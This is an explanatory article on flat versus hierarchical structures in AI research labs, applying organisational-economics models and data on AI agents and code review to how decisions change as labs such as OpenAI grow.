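# Flat and Hierarchical Structures in AI Research Labs, and How Decisions Change as Labs Grow

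## What do "flat" and "hierarchical" mean in an AI research lab?

An AI research lab is an organisation that develops new artificial intelligence systems, now mostly by training large models on specialised chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. All three are companies or parts of companies, and sell access to their models. Labs constantly have to decide which ideas to pursue, who gets the chips and when a model is ready for the public, and they differ a good deal in who makes these decisions.

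A flat organisation has few levels of management and leaves many decisions to the people doing the work. A hierarchical one has several levels, and managers at higher levels can set, approve or overturn the decisions of those below them. Real labs fall between the two and tend to become more hierarchical as they grow.

Current and former OpenAI employees told The Information, a technology news outlet, that the company owed much of its success to a flat structure, with relatively few managers over the technical teams. The same article included a chart of 24 key decision-makers. The two are compatible because people use "flat" to mean at least four different things.

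### Four meanings of "flat"

- Few layers. A layer is one level of management between the staff who do the work and the chief executive.
- Wide spans of control. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager.
- Equal titles. A new graduate and a twenty-year veteran have the same words on their business cards.
- Decisions left to researchers. Projects start because a researcher proposes them and gets going (bottom-up research), not because a manager assigns them.

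The wider its managers' spans, the fewer layers a lab of a given size needs. If every manager has *s* direct reports, and *L* layers of managers sit below the chief executive, there is room for *s*^(*L*+1) people at the bottom. One layer is therefore enough for 400 people with spans of 20, but only 49 with spans of seven. The Information's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart updated in July 2026, put the company's staff at roughly 4,500, which would require two layers with spans of 20 and four with spans of seven. No company has perfectly even spans, but a large lab that wants few layers still needs wide spans.

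A lab can have a flat reporting structure and still give researchers little say over their work. Suppose a lab has 400 researchers and 20 managers, each with 20 reports. All the managers report to the chief executive, and everyone has the same title. In layers, spans and titles, this is about as flat as a lab of 400 can be. But the chief executive writes the project list every quarter, and nobody may run an experiment that is not on it. A researcher would have more say over her own work in a lab with three layers, teams of five and ten job grades if that lab let anyone start a project and gave them the chips to try it.

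Bell Labs, the research and development arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, was close to that second lab. It had over 14,000 employees in 1965. In *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, Noll (2015) lists five ranks between a working scientist and the president in the 1960s: supervisors, department heads, directors, executive directors and vice presidents. Yet Noll, who worked there at the time, counts the freedom to pursue long-term fundamental research among the lab's strengths, and credits the monopoly's money for it. His memoir is a fond one, and only about 6% of the staff belonged to the formal Research Area, so most of Bell Labs may have felt rather different. Still, Bell Labs is a decent counterexample to the idea that many layers must mean little freedom.

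Of the four meanings, who decides matters most for how research goes, and it is also the hardest to observe from outside. Outsiders can count the layers on an organisation chart or look up titles on LinkedIn, but they can't see who won the last argument about chips.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows far more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

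Their model has one boss and one subordinate, who can carry out one project or none. They have at least three projects to choose from, which look identical at the start, and some are bad enough that neither person would want to pick one at random. Both can put effort into finding out more. With probability *E*, the boss learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate does so with probability *e*. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite, which may be a different project, is worth *b* to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets *αB* on average, where *α* is between zero and one and measures how well his choice serves her. Likewise, if hers goes ahead, he gets *βb*.

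Now give the boss formal authority. With probability *E* she is informed and picks her own favourite. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* she is uninformed but he is informed, so she approves whatever he proposes, because guessing would be worse. In the remaining cases nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the expected payoffs are:

- boss: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*
- subordinate: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb*

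When a head of research approves a researcher's proposal without knowing enough to judge it, the researcher has real authority but no formal authority. As an invented example, suppose she properly investigates 30% of proposals, and researchers understand their own options 80% of the time. Researchers then effectively decide 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. If the lab grows and she can investigate only 10% of proposals, their share rises to 72%, even though the formal rules are the same.

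When the superior checks more, her subordinate has less reason to investigate. An extra unit of his effort is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him, which shrinks as *E* rises because she is more likely to step in. He may also tell her less if their aims are far enough apart, for fear that she will use the information to overrule him. Giving him the formal right to decide strengthens his reason to investigate, because she can no longer overrule him even when she is well informed, but she loses control over which project gets chosen.

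Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while the boss keeps formal authority. One is a wide span of control, because each additional subordinate makes it harder for the boss to monitor each of them. Urgent decisions have the same effect, as does having several superiors who must all agree before they intervene. So a lab where each manager has many reports will tend to leave decisions to its researchers, whether or not anyone intended it.

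The model is very simplified. People in it know either everything or nothing, and it predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. But it shows how easily real authority can be lost. A researcher may have chosen her own projects for years without ever having the right to, and a boss who finds time to look into them, or starts to care more about the outcome, can take back the choice without any reorganisation.

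### One title for (nearly) all technical staff

OpenAI uses a shared job title, "member of technical staff", which people often cite as a sign of flatness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a 2026 Business Insider article.

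The title "member of the technical staff" is much older than OpenAI. Noll recalls that even the president of Bell Labs called himself one. It is unclear whether OpenAI borrowed the title from Bell Labs. Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and AT&T also use it, so OpenAI could have picked it up elsewhere.

Bell Labs ranked its staff in several ways. There were three grades of professional staff below "member of technical staff". Every year, department heads met to rank all their members of technical staff against one another, a director settled the final order, and managers then compared each person's rank with their salary. By the 1980s and 1990s, the title itself also had grades. The physics-history pages of the American Institute of Physics list some Bell Labs scientists as "Distinguished Member".

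The AI labs have gone further than older technology firms in hiding rank. Dunham (2026) interviewed Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economic analyst at the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, for *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* Wilkie-Rogers found that older firms nearly always add a qualifier such as "senior" or "principal" to the title, while the AI labs give it without one, whether people arrive from an internship or a director's job. The title covers 30% of staff at OpenAI, 33% at Anthropic, and 75% at Thinking Machines Lab, a newer and smaller company. These figures are approximate because they come from job postings and LinkedIn profiles.

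The shared title blurs the distinction between researcher and engineer and reduces the outward signs of seniority, which may make it easier for a newcomer to argue with a veteran. Pay still varies widely under the same title, with salaries at OpenAI ranging from $210,000 to $530,000 in visa filings that Business Insider reported in 2025. Wilkie-Rogers understands from people at Anthropic that the company also still has internal levels and pay bands. Labs that use the shared title still have senior posts, too. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced that three leaders were taking on additional responsibilities as the company scaled. The title gives almost no indication of who can cancel a project.

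### One owner for each project

The other device, the "directly responsible individual" (DRI), has much more to do with decisions. Ojstersek (2026) describes it in *Inside OpenAI's Engineering Culture*, drawing on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, head of engineering for ChatGPT. Each project at OpenAI has one DRI, who has the authority to make decisions for the whole project and is responsible for the result. Some other companies appoint separate DRIs for design, product and engineering.

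Having a DRI removes a lot of hierarchy inside a project, because the DRI does not need three department heads to agree or a chain of managers to approve each choice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this looks like delegation of formal authority over a limited set of questions. The project's members are still not equal, because only the DRI can settle an argument.

Giving each project a directly responsible individual (DRI) also leaves open who decides between projects. Choudhry's example is Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three to five teams, some of them outside the ChatGPT organisation, worked on the same idea in parallel before the company brought them together under one direction. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, remembers three or four Codex prototypes and writes that small groups usually began such efforts "without asking permission". The lead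 of Codex told him to think of researchers as their own "mini-executive". French-Owen was there for just over a year, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (see also Willison, 2025). His account agrees with that of Choudhry, a serving manager, on how projects start, but merging rival teams is a decision above any one project's DRI.

Choudhry estimates that around 80% of ideas come from the bottom up, with leaders setting direction through a few key metrics. He manages the organisation he is describing, and his estimate counts ideas, not the people or chips each idea gets. Leaders can still make most of the decisions about which ideas to pursue in a company where staff propose nearly all of them. On The Engineering Leadership Podcast's *How OpenAI’s engineering org is reshaping teams, roles and workflows* (2026), he also discussed how to keep leaders from becoming the bottleneck,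 and when to drop a project and move its people elsewhere.

### The decisions that matter, and why compute is special

The question "Who decides?" is too vague for a whole lab because different people or groups can hold the recognised power to make each of the five most important decisions. This power is called a decision right.

- What to research. This includes the balance between improving current models and exploratory research, whose payoff is uncertain or distant.
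- Who gets compute, the processing power that researchers use for experiments and that the company uses to train and serve its models.
- Whom to hire. This shapes later decisions, since new staff bring their own priorities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs grew from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open roles in a year.
- What to publish. A paper earns its authors a reputation and helps the field, but competitors can read it too.
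- What to release, and with what safeguards. OpenAI's head of preparedness runs tests for dangerous capabilities, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that this work feeds directly into decisions on whether and how models go out.

A lab can be flat about research and hierarchical about releases. It might sensibly let individuals choose small experiments, because a bad one wastes a week, and have its leaders decide on releases, because a bad one can hurt outsiders and is hard to take back.

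Compute makes an AI lab very different from a university department. A professor who wins a grant can mostly spend it as she likes without taking anything from her colleagues. In an AI lab, projects share a pool of chips with each other and with paying customers, so a chip that one project uses is unavailable to the others. If the invented lab of 400 researchers has 10,000 chips and the main training run takes 8,000, the rest come to five per researcher. A researcher may be entirely free to choose her topic, but if her idea needs 500 chips, whoever handles compute allocation (the division of chips among projects and products) can veto it.

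Some good research needs very little compute, and the university comparison fits that work better. But many of the ideas that labs care about have to be tested at scale, where the right to choose a project is of little use without the chips to run it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* links several exits from OpenAI to disagreements over resources.

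### OpenAI in dates

- 2015: Brockman, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit arm, and Microsoft makes its first investment.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: The board dismisses Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes a recapitalisation, a reorganisation of its ownership. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps control of the business, now named OpenAI Group PBC.
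- June 2026: OpenAI is hiring senior figures ahead of a planned stock-market listing, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reports.

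## Why does deciding without managers get harder as a group grows?

Thirty researchers can settle most questions by talking, because each can keep track of what the other 29 are doing. Three thousand researchers can't do this, partly because the number of possible conversations between pairs of people grows much faster than the number of people. It also becomes harder to decide who must agree before a project goes ahead, which affects the mistakes the group makes, and to find someone who knows the answer when a researcher gets stuck.

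### Counting pairs

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made the classic argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book on why large software projects run late. If everyone on a project has to coordinate separately with everyone else, the number of pairs grows much faster than the headcount. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 435 for 30 people, 124,750 for 500 and 4,498,500 for 3,000. A hundredfold increase in headcount, from 30 to 3,000, multiplies the number of pairs by more than 10,000.

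If everyone in a group of 30 spent ten minutes a week with each colleague, it would take each person just under five hours, which is tolerable. In a group of 500 it would take 83 hours, and in a group of 3,000 it would take 500, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations people need to have. If everyone except the chief executive has one boss, a company of 3,000 people has 2,999 reporting lines, and that number grows only as fast as the company does.

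The pair counts are an upper limit, since nobody needs to talk to all 2,999 colleagues. If each researcher's work affected only 15 others, whatever the size of the lab, a lab of 30 would have 225 pairs who needed to coordinate and a lab of 3,000 would have 22,500. Coordination would then grow in proportion to headcount, and the lab could get by with little management for much longer. How much harder coordination gets as a lab grows therefore depends on how much of the work affects everyone.

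How an AI lab divides its shared pool of chips affects nearly everyone in it. If 500 researchers bargained over the chips in pairs, they would face up to 124,750 negotiations, while a single allocator could do the same job with 500 requests. This is a reasonable argument for allocating compute centrally, even in a lab where people otherwise prefer to work without managers. The main training run also makes people depend on each other's work, because the data, the network design and the code that runs thousands of chips must all work together.

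Growth also slows a group down temporarily. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and only the people who are already behind can train them.

### Counting layers

A lab that replaces some of these conversations with managers has to choose how many people each manager should have. With spans of eight, one layer of managers below the chief executive has room for 64 researchers, two layers for 512 and three for 4,096. With spans of 25, one layer has room for 625 and two for 15,625. For labs of 500 and 3,000 researchers, that gives:

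| Researchers | Span of control | Layers | Managers below the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 2 | 71 |
| 500 | 25 | 1 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 3 | 428 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 2 | 125 |

Giving each manager 25 reports instead of eight saves the lab of 3,000 a layer and about 300 managers, but it leaves less time for each person. A manager who spends 20 hours a week on her reports can give each of eight people two and a half hours, and each of 25 people only 48 minutes. In 48 minutes she can find out whether someone is stuck, but probably not whether his idea is any good, so she will tend to leave that judgement, and the real authority that goes with it, to him.

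Managers with narrow spans understand the work better, but news has to pass through more of them to reach the chief executive. In the lab of 3,000 with spans of eight, a researcher's news passes through three managers on the way, in four hand-offs. If each hand-off preserved 90% of what mattered (an invented figure), about 66% would arrive. With spans of 25, there would be three hand-offs and about 73% would arrive.

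### How many people should have to say yes?

Pairs and layers affect how much talking a decision takes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how often decisions are wrong. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones, and how an organisation arranges its judges affects how those errors add up.

They compare a "polyarchy" with a hierarchy. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, even if another rejects it. In a hierarchy, a project approved at the lower level must also be approved at the higher one. Suppose there are two reviewers who judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of approving a given project.

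- If either reviewer can approve, the project fails only when both reject it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². It therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².
- If both reviewers must approve, it passes with probability *p*².

Suppose two reviewers judge projects independently, and each approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If approval from either reviewer is enough, 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones get through. If both must approve, 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones get through. Neither rule is better in general, because the first accepts more good projects but also more bad ones.

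To choose between them, we need to know how common good projects are and what a mistake costs. Say that 20 of every 100 proposals are good and that each good one brings in 10 (in whatever unit the lab likes). The results for 100 proposals, with a single reviewer for comparison, are:

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net gain if a bad project costs 1 | Net gain if a bad project costs 5 |
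|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can approve | 18.2 | 40.8 | 141.2 | −22 |
| One reviewer decides | 14 | 24 | 116 | 20 |
| Both reviewers must approve | 9.8 | 7.2 | 90.8 | 62 |

When a bad project costs 1, the loose rule is easily the best, even though more than two thirds of what it approves is bad. When a bad project costs 5, the same rule loses money, and requiring both reviewers is clearly best. The best rule changes at a cost of 2.5, where all three rules bring in 80. The reviewers are equally good at spotting good ideas in the last two columns, which differ only in the cost of a bad project.

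Which rule works better also depends on how many of the proposals are good. If half were good, the loose rule would do better as long as a bad project lost less than 10. If only 5% were good, it would do worse once a bad project lost more than about 0.53. So a small founding team with unusually good ideas can do well by letting anyone start anything, but it might have to stop if the average proposal got worse as the lab grew.

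Requiring approval from every level makes sense only for projects where a mistake would be very expensive. In the lab of 3,000 with spans of eight, a project would need approval from three managers and the chief executive. If each of them approves good projects 70% of the time, only 24% of good projects get all four approvals. When bad projects cost 5, the net gain falls from 62 with two approvals to about 58 with three and 45 with four. When they cost 20, the lab loses 46 with two approvals, but gains about 25 with three and about 35 with four.

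Committees can do better than either simple rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to them in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, noting that collective decisions may avoid some of the worst errors but take up people's time. With the same numbers as before, a committee of three that decides by majority approves 78% of good projects and 22% of bad ones. It gains about 140 when a bad project costs 1, almost as much as the loose rule, and about 70 when a bad project costs 5, more than the strict one. However, three people have to read every proposal. Even if the third reads only when the other two disagree, 100 proposals take 242 readings, compared with 100 for a single reviewer.

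All of this assumes that the reviewers err independently. In a real company, the second reviewer often knows what the first one thought, and both may hold the same fashionable opinion about which methods work. If they always agreed, the second review would only add delay.

Sah and Stiglitz were writing about economic systems and organisations in general, so applying their result to AI labs is an inference, though it seems a fairly natural one. A failed small experiment wastes a few chips for a few days, so a lab loses little by letting any researcher or manager approve one. A large training run can take most of the lab's chips for months, and a bad one uses up chips that other projects needed. A lab could therefore sensibly approve small experiments freely while being strict about large training runs. If its largest runs get more expensive as it grows, more of its spending will go to runs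 that need strict approval, even if its leaders value researchers' freedom as much as before.

Codex at OpenAI roughly fits this pattern. The rival prototypes were easy to start, and the company stepped in later to merge them. OpenAI's leaders eventually began ranking projects against one another, which is a stricter arrangement.

### Passing hard questions up

People also go to a manager because they are stuck. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) builds a theory of hierarchy on this. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass harder ones to a specialised problem solver, who may pass the hardest to someone above them. Garicano shows that this is a natural way to organise knowledge when it is hard to match each problem with a person who can solve it.

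Specialization saves time because not everyone has to learn everything. Suppose a certain kind of failure takes 100 hours to learn about and comes up in one problem out of a hundred. If all 500 researchers in a lab learned about it, they would spend 50,000 hours. Five specialists could learn it in a total of 500 hours, and everyone else would only need to know to ask them.

The theory also gives a formula for the span of control. Suppose each researcher meets one problem per week and passes a share *q* of them up, and each question takes up *h* weeks of the helper's time. With *n* researchers, the helper spends *n* × *q* × *h* weeks answering questions every week. She has only one week, so the most researchers she can support is

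*n* = 1/(*h* × *q*).

If each question takes half a week (*h* = 0.5) and researchers pass 20% of their problems up, the span is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. If they pass only 10% up, the span is 20. Better training, good documentation and shared tools can widen spans without making anyone work harder, because they reduce the number of questions or the time each one takes.

Rapid hiring narrows spans. Suppose, using invented percentages, that veterans pass up 10% of their problems and newcomers 30%, and that a lab of only veterans can have spans of 20. If the lab triples in size and keeps all its veterans, two thirds of its people are new, the average share of problems passed up rises to about 23%, and the span drops to between eight and nine. A company that tripled as fast as OpenAI did in French-Owen's time there would need many more people to answer questions before the newcomers had learned enough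 to help.

Size also makes specialists worth having. Say that each researcher runs into one problem a week, and that 20% of all problems go to a first level of helpers, 5% go on to a second level and 1% reach a third, with each problem taking half a week at every level. A lab of 30 researchers then needs three first-level helpers, but the second level has only enough work to fill 75% of one person's time, and the third only 15%. The person who knows about the rarest problems has to spend most of her time on something else, and is probably just another researcher. A lab of 3,000 needs 300 helpers at the first level, 75 at the second and 15 at the third, so it has enough rare problems to occupy 15 specialists full-time.

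In Garicano's model, people higher up the hierarchy know more about hard problems than the people below them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the boss often approves a proposal because her subordinate knows more than she does. Both situations arise in an AI lab. Someone who has watched ten large training runs fail is likely to know why the next one is failing, so it can make sense for questions about how to run a large job to go up several levels. But a researcher who has spent two years on an idea likely understands it better than anyone above her, which is a reason to keep choices between research ideas near the bottom.

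Garicano's theory explains why a large lab needs people who specialise in hard problems, but it gives much less reason for those people to decide who gets the chips. A lab could employ experts whom anyone can consult, without giving them any say over projects, pay or promotion.

### Jo Freeman on groups without structure

A lab that gives up formal authority may still have informal authority. Jo Freeman, a feminist organiser and political scientist, made this argument in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) about groups in the American women's liberation movement, many of which had rejected leaders and rules on principle. In her view, any group that stays together for a while develops a structure, and the only choice is whether to make it explicit.

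In a group without formal rules, she argues, friends who talk to one another outside meetings become an elite, without necessarily planning to. They hear news first, discuss it together and arrive at the meeting with their minds mostly made up. Other people listen to them because they seem to know what is going on. Newcomers don't know how decisions get made and can't easily find out. The group can't take away the elite's power because it never granted it, and members who object to a decision have no one to hold responsible.

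Suppose an AI lab has no formal hierarchy and no official process for dividing up chips. The researchers who joined in the first year know the person who runs the cluster, and they message her when they need something. A researcher who arrived last month doesn't know this, so she waits for a process that doesn't exist, and her experiment doesn't run. With a manager who published a budget and kept a queue, she might have less freedom in theory but get more chips.

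Freeman did think that unstructured groups could work if they were small and fairly similar in outlook, had a specific task, communicated a lot, and had little specialisation, so that more than one person could do any given job. A founding team of a dozen researchers meets most of these conditions, while a lab of 3,000 meets almost none. Even a small lab may be too specialised, though, if only one person really understands how to keep the cluster running.

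Freeman wanted groups to democratically give specific people authority over specific tasks and hold them responsible to the group, rather than adopt an ordinary corporate hierarchy. She also recommended rotating jobs, spreading information widely and giving members equal access to resources. OpenAI's directly responsible individuals partly resemble the people Freeman wanted to put in charge of tasks, since everyone can see who decides, but she would have wanted the members to choose them.

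Her essay draws on her experience in the movement and includes no data, so we can't learn from it how often informal elites form or how much harm they do. Formal hierarchies also have friendships and back channels. Her argument is strongest against the belief that having no managers guarantees everyone in a lab an equal say.

### Can small teams avoid the problem?

One reply is to keep groups small. Cathy Levine, another feminist writer, answered Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* by defending small groups whose members trust each other. People who design companies often make the related argument that a large organisation has much less to coordinate if it consists of small teams that can work independently.

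The arithmetic partly supports this. If 500 people are split into 50 teams of ten, each team has 45 internal pairs, for 2,250 in all. If one person from each team also keeps in touch with one person from every other team, that adds 1,225 pairs. The total of 3,475 is less than 3% of the 124,750 pairs in the undivided group.

A lab of 3,000 people in 300 teams has 13,500 pairs within teams and 44,850 links between teams, far fewer in total than the 4.5 million pairs possible without teams. But each team's representative now has 299 counterparts, so the representatives have the same problem as a flat lab of 300 people. They could form groups of their own and send representatives to a smaller meeting, but that would give the lab levels again. Brooks proposed a similar structure for software, with teams of about ten each working around one chief programmer, whom he compared to a surgeon. A project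 with 200 people would then need to coordinate only 20 minds.

If teams are independent, they don't need to coordinate with each other, and the lab can grow without this problem. Exploratory research is fairly easy to divide into independent teams, because a team studying a new training method can often ignore a team studying robotics, but work on a single flagship model is hard to divide.

Compute also becomes harder to divide without managers. The invented lab with 400 researchers has 2,000 chips left over from the main training run. It could give each of its 40 ten-person teams 50 chips to use without asking permission. That would be enough for some ideas, but a team that needed 500 chips would have to persuade nine other teams to contribute theirs, unless somebody held back some of the chips and decided who got them. As the important experiments get larger, that person will control more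 of the chips.

### Do AI agents change the sums?

The workers in these calculations have all been people, but AI labs now give a good deal of research work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. If one researcher with several agents can do what a team used to do, a lab might need fewer people and fewer managers, but somebody has to supervise the agents.

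Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to hierarchies like Garicano's, in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people help them with the exceptions. In their model, computing power produces AI agents that can either work by themselves or only give advice. Agents that work by themselves mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, who gain many workers to help. Agents that only give advice mainly benefit the least knowledgeable people, who can solve more problems without asking a person. By the span formula, an AI adviser that cuts the share of problems passed up from 20% to 10% doubles the number of researchers each expert can support.

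Their model ranks everyone on a single scale, so that whoever knows more can solve every problem that someone who knows less can solve. Today's AI models don't fit on such a scale very well, since they are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (2024), a follow-up on hierarchies of humans and AI, drops the single scale. In this version, a human and an AI can each solve some problems that the other can't, and by combining their knowledge they can solve some that neither could solve alone. When compute is abundant, human time limits the number of these partnerships.

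OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use agents. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Better agents may not explain all of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated.

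On average, each researcher ran these agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. That is well ahead of most Codex users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and outside academics, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that just over 10% of users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

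Garicano's formula gives a rough estimate of how many agents one researcher can look after, if each agent is treated as a worker who passes unfinished tasks up to the researcher and *h* stays at 0.5, which is a guess. In March, agents failed to finish 77% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so one researcher could support about 2.6 agents. By October, the failure rate had fallen to 54% and the number of agents had risen to 3.7. The number also varies widely with the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the software that serves finished models. By the same formula, one researcher could support more than nine agents on the checks but fewer than three on the inference code.

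But somebody should also check the finished tasks. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as the agent spent on it, the October span falls from 3.7 to about 3.2. Even if agents finished every task without help, one researcher could check the work of only ten. If the agents then became twice as fast but each check took as long as before, she could check the work of only five, because each agent would produce twice as much to read.

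There is already some evidence of this burden. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

The best evidence on what happens to review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have gone into the product). The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests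 a month to 44.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

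The researchers found no sudden drop in code quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. They caution that this measure would miss many defects and any long-term damage to the code. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the study is stronger evidence that AI raised output than of the size of the increase. The researchers' more conservative estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

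AI developers' public code looks similar in places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, so a few very active people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the tools arrived, so their work was already getting less review than other people's. These results may not hold for labs' private code.

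In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a company goes from two approvals to one if it drops the human reviewer and keeps the automated one, and from one to two if it adds an automated reviewer and still requires a human. Either change might be sensible, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. But an AI reviewer may well make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model, and then its approval is worth less than a second person's.

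In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A cut that size would leave a team of ten with 15 pairs of people to coordinate instead of 45, and a lab that went from 3,000 people to 1,800 would lose almost two thirds of its pairs. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to choose whom to cut. OpenAI itself kept growing, to roughly 4,500 people by July 2026. So far it seems to have used its agents to do more work, not to reduce its staff.

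Agents also compete for the lab's chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, more than the top salary in the visa filings that Business Insider reported. OpenAI surely pays less than that to run agents on its own models, but *The Turing Valley*'s assumption that compute is abundant still fits such a lab rather badly. Whoever divides up the compute must also decide how many agents each researcher may run.

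Agents also change the organisation chart, even if nobody redraws it. A researcher with four agents sets their tasks, answers their questions and approves their work. If we count the agents as the ones doing the work, she is now a manager, and a lab of 3,000 such researchers has an extra layer of management with 12,000 agents below it. At the software company, meanwhile, managers went back to writing code. Their output rose by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than any other group's, although that estimate covers only 42 managers. The difference between managing and doing the work may matter less in a lab where everyone does some of both.

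He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. It would be hard to leave that decision to each developer, because a developer with 44 changes a month waiting for approval has an obvious reason to exempt them from review.

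## Do flat teams and flat companies do better work?

Scientists seem to write more original papers in teams where many members share the leading work, although one large study finds the opposite when "leading" means coming up with the idea. Flat start-ups tend to be more creative but do worse commercially. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and many of the effects are small.

### Who leads on a scientific paper?

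Many journals now make authors state who did what. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 of these statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, about two thirds of them from *PLOS ONE*. They checked which of the 25 most common activities the same people tended to do. Conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing went together, and anyone who did such work counted as a leader. Everyone else counted as support, either direct (collecting data, running experiments) or indirect (commenting, editing).

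The L-ratio is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors. A paper with one leader among five authors has an L-ratio of 0.2, and if all five lead, the ratio is 1. The average is about 0.4. The ratio measures how widely a team shares the leading work on one paper, not how many managers sit above the team.

Most papers carry no such statement, so Xu and his co-authors trained a neural network to estimate each author's role from signs such as career age and earlier publications, then applied it to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. The estimated L-ratios correlate with the real ones at 0.66, so they capture about 44% of the variation. Much of the evidence is therefore about teams whose flatness was inferred from their authors' career records.

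To measure originality, they used two scores. A paper is novel if it combines topics that rarely appear together. It is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. The disruption score is

*D* = (*f* − *b*)/(*f* + *b* + *r*),

where *f* is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *b* is the number that cite both it and its references, and *r* is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, *D* is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The idea is that people who cite a paper alone treat it as a fresh start. It is a rather indirect measure, because it also depends on citation habits, including how many references the paper has in the first place.

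Flatter teams were more likely to write papers that ranked in the top 10% for novelty, and their papers were more disruptive. These papers drew fewer citations in their first ten years but more after 20 years. Supporting authors were more productive in flat teams, while leaders were more productive in hierarchical ones. This gives senior scientists a selfish reason to prefer hierarchical teams, even if science as a whole benefits less.

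Xu and colleagues found that the same scientist did more original work when her team was flatter, even after they held constant the field and the team's size, funding and members' career ages. They compared each scientist with herself because original people might simply like working in flat teams.

This comparison controls for differences in lasting talent, but not for differences between projects. Suppose a biologist has one strange idea and one routine one. She might invite two friends to think through the strange one with her, and give four assistants instructions for the routine one. Her flat team would write the more original paper, but only because it started with the more original idea. The researchers themselves say causality remains unclear.

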